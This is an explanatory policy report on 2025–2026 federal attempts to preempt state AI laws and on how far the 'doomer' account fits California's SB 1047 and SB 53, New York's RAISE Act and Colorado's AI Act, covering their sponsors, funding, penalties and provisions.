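The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation naming "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that make AI models alter truthful answers and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The evaluation would not change anyone's legal duties, so states would have trouble challenging it in court. Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the draft did not define a "truthful" output or a burdensome law, and the signed order does not define them either. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's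 main attempts to override state laws and included the order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement, but no Commerce list.

States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds from the BEAD broadband program, which is money they had planned to spend on something other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for all states. The final version of the summer moratorium would have applied only to states that accepted new money, but the order threatens any state whose laws the administration dislikes.

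Congress set the formula for dividing this money and did not tie it to AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island stopped the Transportation Department from requiring states to help enforce immigration law in return for grants, partly because the department had gone beyond what Congress allowed. But a broadband case might be harder for states to win, because Congress told courts to overturn decisions about this program only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. Bullock said "no one knows for sure" whether the administration can legally withhold the money.

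The threat could work without a court's approval, because a state might wait years for its money. Small rural states need that money much more than California or New York, so the order would put the most pressure on Republican states and the least on the states that had passed the frontier safety laws.

**Other grants.** The order also directs every agency to review, in consultation with Sacks, whether it could attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. The draft did not require agencies to consult him. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. The order sets no deadline for the review, and whether the conditions are legal will differ from grant to grant.

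Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the FCC was to begin deciding whether to adopt a federal reporting standard that would override state ones. This seems aimed at laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The legal obstacle is that Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

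The order told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a state law forces a developer to deceive customers if it makes the developer's model less accurate for the sake of fairness. Bullock found no earlier case of the FTC using this ban to override a state civil rights or consumer law. He also noted that Colorado's act covered only discrimination that was already "unlawful", so it would not have required a false answer unless some other law did.

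On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline, the FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to ask for comments on a proposed statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced its law by then. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and a policy statement on its own generally cannot do so.

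The threats did not stop state legislators. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Thirty-six state attorneys general signed a joint statement against broad federal preemption.

### The White House framework and the House bill

The order also told Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to write a proposal for Congress. The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and again asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion". Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the White House's main targets as state laws that make frontier developers report on safety or expose them to liability for catastrophes. SB 53 is one of these laws, though the order's text no longer mentioned it.

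Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, later agreed with the White House to combine preemption with a package of online safety bills that included her Kids Online Safety Act. Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz’s Hands Now* reported in August that even Cruz's colleagues did not know whether he would take it up. Blackburn's agreement with the White House fits the position she took when she abandoned the moratorium.

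The bill that went furthest in dealing with frontier models came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the 269-page draft they published on June 4. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

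The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack. California's SB 53 uses the same two numbers and the same revenue threshold. A leading House Republican was proposing to adopt much of SB 53 nationally, six months after the White House had considered calling the law's premise speculative.

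Trade groups for large technology firms praised the draft, while Public Citizen objected that it left out discrimination, fraud and harm to young people's mental health (CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology firms, published a poll in which 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risks.

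Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it would stop states from imposing new duties on them in only three areas: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports.

### Cruz and the power to block models

In the Senate, Cruz, John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a stronger bill. Its central idea was a "duty of care", which would legally require developers to design the most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such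 as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

Days later Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. This is weaker than a licensing regime, because a company would not need permission for every model. The government would have to act to stop a release and then defend its decision in court. But it goes well beyond California's SB 53, which does not let the state block a model.

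Cruz had dismissed AI's existential dangers in 2024 and opposed even mild rules in 2025. In September 2026 he wrote on X that he was working to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Todd Young of Indiana, a Republican on his committee, thought Cruz had once wanted no AI legislation at all and had changed his mind. The override of state laws that Cruz was negotiating was also much narrower than the moratorium.

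Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the main dispute in the senators' talks was over who would run the safety tests. Stan also reported that Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI bills before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. The senators had published no text by September 14. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered their bill the most likely route to a law that year. Trump said on September 14 that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign the bill.

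The November elections changed who will write the next version. Democrats won the Senate 56–44 and at least 259 House seats, so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and the Commerce Committee in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. States could still set stricter rules, just as they can set a minimum wage above the federal one. This would remove much of the point of preemption for companies, since they would still have to follow the strictest states' laws.

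At a panel in Washington on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, asked for one standard that companies could follow everywhere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, was willing to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Any bill the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

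## How accurate was the "doomer" account of state AI laws?

The "doomer" account was partly right about a few bills on frontier models and wrong about state AI laws as a whole. People worried about catastrophe sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and a few donors had paid for much of their movement. But only two of the 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 were about catastrophic risk, and neither includes a licensing requirement, a ban or a prison sentence.

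### Who was behind the frontier bills

SB 1047 fits Sacks's description best. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they helped propose it and campaign for it. One of SB 1047's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization had earlier proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, began with a letter from AI company employees that mentioned human extinction, then recommended the bill as protection against that danger.

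Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who worked on the bill, told The New Republic for *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) that no American jurisdiction had previously said so clearly that catastrophic risk from advanced AI was worth taking seriously. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, lists "loss of control" among the dangers that concerned lawmakers.

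These people did not necessarily expect extinction. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, and the heads of two of SB 1047's sponsors told Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. The text of SB 1047 supports that answer, although it was a convenient one for them to give. The bill covered harms such as mass casualties from weapons and cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

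People outside the safety movement also did much to shape SB 53. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models, and Wiener based the new bill on the group's report. One of the three was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticized SB 1047 and whose start-up had raised money from Andreessen Horowitz. The state Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0.

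Two Democratic legislators, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored New York's RAISE Act. When the bill passed the Senate, Gounardes (2025) compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version replaced much of the original text with text from California's law. According to Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

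Democratic legislators led by State Senator Robert Rodriguez wrote Colorado's AI Act to prevent discrimination, which had nothing to do with this movement's concerns. Some Democrats even thought the movement was distracting lawmakers from laws of this kind, which Sacks called "woke AI". The eight members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 complained that it concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs.

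### How many state laws were about catastrophe?

In *Patchwork or Consensus*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) tested Sacks's claim that 1,200 bills showed "50 states going in 50 different directions". Hayden wrote that 136 of the 1,136 AI bills in 2025 became law, and that 26 of those laws regulated AI companies or businesses that use AI.

Hayden took these figures from *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. MultiState lists all 26 laws, and only SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act was still awaiting the governor's signature when MultiState made the list, but it appears in the firm's year-end update, *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

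| | November 21, 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 1,136 | 1,208 |
| Enacted | 136 | 144 |
| Laws with duties for private developers or users of AI | 26 | 28 |
| Laws on catastrophic risk | 1 | 2 |

At the end of the year, laws on catastrophic risk made up 7% of the laws that put duties on private firms and 1.4% of all 144 AI laws. Nearly half of the 144 dealt with deepfakes. Most of the other laws regulating business were narrow. For example, Oregon barred companies from giving software the title of nurse, and California required food delivery apps to let dissatisfied customers reach a person. Five laws on the November list restricted AI in health care, several by barring insurers from denying payment for treatment based on software alone.

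This count is strong evidence against the idea that doomers were behind state AI laws in general. It is weaker evidence about their influence, because it gives a law on nurses' titles the same weight as a law on the most powerful AI models. Companies tend to follow California's rules nationwide, so SB 53 may matter more to AI developers than all the other laws on the list.

MultiState notes that states enact less than 15% of the bills introduced on any subject, so lawmakers were passing AI bills at about the normal rate.

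Other organizations give other totals for 2025, mainly because they define an AI bill differently:

- MultiState counts anything related to AI, including study groups, driverless cars and money for computer science courses. It also counts New York's paired Assembly and Senate bills separately when legislators introduce them, but as one law if they pass.
- The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,033 bills, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). About a quarter of them concerned health care or the government's own use of AI.
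- A Vanderbilt University database contained 1,065 bills on August 11, when several legislatures were still meeting, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).
- The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* covers only 210 bills, because the group leaves out most of those that would not affect industry. States enacted about 9% of them, which is about 19 laws.

About one bill in ten became law in both the largest and the smallest of these counts.

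Hayden also counted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, of which 33 regulated developers or business users. If he used MultiState's test, only seven of the 33 date from 2023 and 2024, so he may have used a stricter one. His institute opposed the moratorium, and his conclusion that the states share a "growing consensus" goes further than his figures support. Laws on the same subject can impose different duties, which is what companies mean by a patchwork. The consensus is clearest for frontier models, where New York copied California.

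### Did the laws contain the drastic measures?

The drastic proposals of 2023 and 2024 included permits for training, limits on open models and prison terms. SB 1047 came closest to them in its early drafts.

The April 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have required a senior executive of each covered company to certify compliance every year "under penalty of perjury" (California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). Opponents warned that start-up founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes. The warning had some basis, since an executive who lied could have gone to prison, but it was grossly exaggerated because perjury requires a deliberate lie and the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

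From 2028, the June version would have required a developer to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee's staff wrote that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". This was literally true, since a private auditor would have issued the certificate, but the effect on developers would have been much the same as a license requirement.

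Lawmakers removed both provisions before passing the bill. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaces the certificate with a yearly audit, and the statement under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement.

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the other laws. The RAISE Act has two columns because New York passed it in June 2025 and then rewrote it. Governor Hochul signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

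| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, 2026 | Colorado's AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government permit to train or release | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model | If it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No | If it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No | No |
| Cap on training compute | No | No | No | No | No |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems |
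| Prison | No | No | No | No | No |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by consumer protection law |
| Main backers | Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Wiener; Encode Justice, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Bores and Gounardes | Bores and Gounardes, after talks with Hochul | Rodriguez and other Democrats |

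The ban on releasing dangerous models is the only drastic measure in the table. It was in SB 1047 and in the first version of the RAISE Act, which defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage (Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Under both bills, the company would have tested its model and decided for itself whether to release it, and the state could have sued if it thought the decision was wrong, so neither bill amounted to licensing. Hochul's negotiations removed New York's ban, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

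SB 1047 had other demanding provisions. Developers would have needed the ability to shut down any covered model they controlled, though not copies that other people had downloaded. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold for covered models.

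SB 53 has none of these. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it, but the state specifies only the topics the plan must cover. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and lists Wiener's concessions to opponents. He dropped compulsory audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

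SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about a patchwork of laws. It overrides local rules on the same subject and allows California to accept a company's compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

Colorado's act burdened ordinary businesses more than the other laws did, because it required risk management programs and impact assessments and applied to companies that merely used AI. Even Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, which defends state laws, reports AI policy expert Dean Ball's objection that the act's requirements were too vague and broad. This was the best argument against the act, and it did not depend on fear of superintelligence. No state copied the act in 2025. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* found that lawmakers were moving toward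 narrower rules, mostly about disclosure.

### Was there a funded network?

Sacks was right that rich donors had built a large and well-connected movement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that this produced staff for AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some people moved from the labs to advocacy groups. Jeffrey Ladish, for example, worked on security at Anthropic before he founded Palisade Research.

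The donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. Their investments are better evidence of shared interests than the marriage and job changes that Sacks listed on his podcast.

Some of the money now pays for persuasion. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety. ControlAI's own videos got about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video it paid a YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million. Sacks could reasonably call this propaganda money. But both programs began in 2025, too late to explain why Colorado passed its act or why California's legislature passed SB 1047. They also don't seem to have changed what people worry about most. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind lost jobs and damage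 to human relationships.

Grants explain how these groups could afford lawyers and lobbyists, but not whether the staff believed what they said. Better evidence is how the groups reacted when a donor's interests conflicted with their stated views. In 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047. If the safety groups had been working for Anthropic's investors, they should have supported the request, but according to Vox reporting that Lovely cites, it was a "major disappointment" to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, later complained that many people in the movement were "too cozy with AI companies". He was describing a reluctance to hurt the companies, which would have made the movement's proposals milder.

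The other side also had money and connections. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047. OpenAI later subpoenaed Calvin for all his documents about SB 53. Leading the Future started with $100 million for elections, and by April 2026 Sacks had started his own AI super PAC.

Nobody has published full totals for what each side spent on state bills, so any comparison is rough. If 3% of Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion went to advocacy, the upper limit of the former Center for AI Policy employee's estimate, the total would be $48 million over about a decade. That is about half of what the Leading the Future network announced on its first day.

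Critics of the industry also judge people by their funders. Lovely pointed out that Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who opposed SB 1047, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and investors, and that her daughter worked for Google's legal team. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too young to regulate, and her funding doesn't determine whether she was right. Funding can also be a poor guide to people's views. The New Republic mentioned with some sarcasm that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's company, but the report Li helped lead became the basis of a law that Marc Andreessen opposed.

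### Did the laws serve Anthropic?

Anthropic had something to gain from SB 53. The legislature noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily but that some companies' reporting was poor. A law that makes everyone publish costs a company with a good plan very little and protects it from competitors who save money by skipping the work.

SB 53 also resembles what Anthropic had requested a year earlier. In its "support if amended" letter on SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to let developers write their own safety plans instead of enforcing standards before any harm occurred. In return, a developer whose plan fell short of best practice would share liability if that failure contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 relies on company-written plans but adds no such liability, so Anthropic got a lighter law than the one it had proposed. Its lobbying may have helped shape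 the law, though the committee's staff credited the governor's working group with the design.

SB 53 puts a lighter burden on small competitors, as Amodei pointed out in his reply to Sacks. But companies that earn less than $500 million a year are only partly exempt. If they train a frontier model, they still have to report incidents and publish basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same two-tier system in New York. Both states' rules apply only to companies that train frontier models, so they don't cover the great majority of start-ups, which build products on other companies' models.

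The penalties are also too small to protect anyone's market. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, and Dario Amodei said in October 2025 that Anthropic was earning $7 billion a year. Under SB 1047, the largest fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any model it covered. A company that wanted rules to hurt its rivals should have preferred SB 1047, but Anthropic tried to soften it. In 2024 Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047 and later opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it.

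Anthropic therefore probably benefited only a little, mainly because the law made its competitors do what it was already doing.

### From "some advocates want this" to "this law leads to it"

Much of the "doomer" charge depended on a prediction that a mild law supported by people with drastic aims would lead to drastic laws. Few people said that SB 53 itself banned or licensed anything.

The best reason to believe this is that a mild law makes a stricter one easier to pass. SB 53 gives California a legal definition of a frontier model, an office that receives incident reports and a yearly recommendation on whether to change the definitions. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California's legislators also wrote that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that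 "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Some supporters, including the Center for AI Safety, had wanted more. By September 2026 senators were discussing a federal power to block unsafe models, so those who predicted in 2025 that lawmakers would seek more than reporting rules were right.

The best reason to doubt the "doomer" account is that the state laws kept getting weaker. California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how New York removed its ban on dangerous releases and cut its penalties by 90%. Colorado delayed its act and then replaced it. The advocates' earlier wishes predicted all three outcomes poorly because legislators and governors also listened to companies, which had more influence over the final texts. In Congress, the senators negotiating the power to block models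 included Ted Cruz and John Thune, whom nobody had accused of belonging to the doomer network.

The text of a bill can show how easily its requirements might be expanded. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold without a new vote, so opponents had good reason to ask what that agency might do. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but Wiener removed it, and the state's Department of Technology can now only make recommendations. Turning SB 53 into a licensing law would require persuading the legislature and the governor again.

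The same reasoning would count against the moratorium, since the temporary ban on internet access taxes that inspired it became permanent. Its supporters would have answered that senators should judge the text as written, which is also the best defense of SB 53.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who favored much stricter rules, called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" in his *Guide to SB 1047*. He expected heavier bills if it failed, not as a result of its passing. SB 53 could also weaken the case for drastic measures. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that companies report, and if few are serious, it will be harder to argue for licensing.
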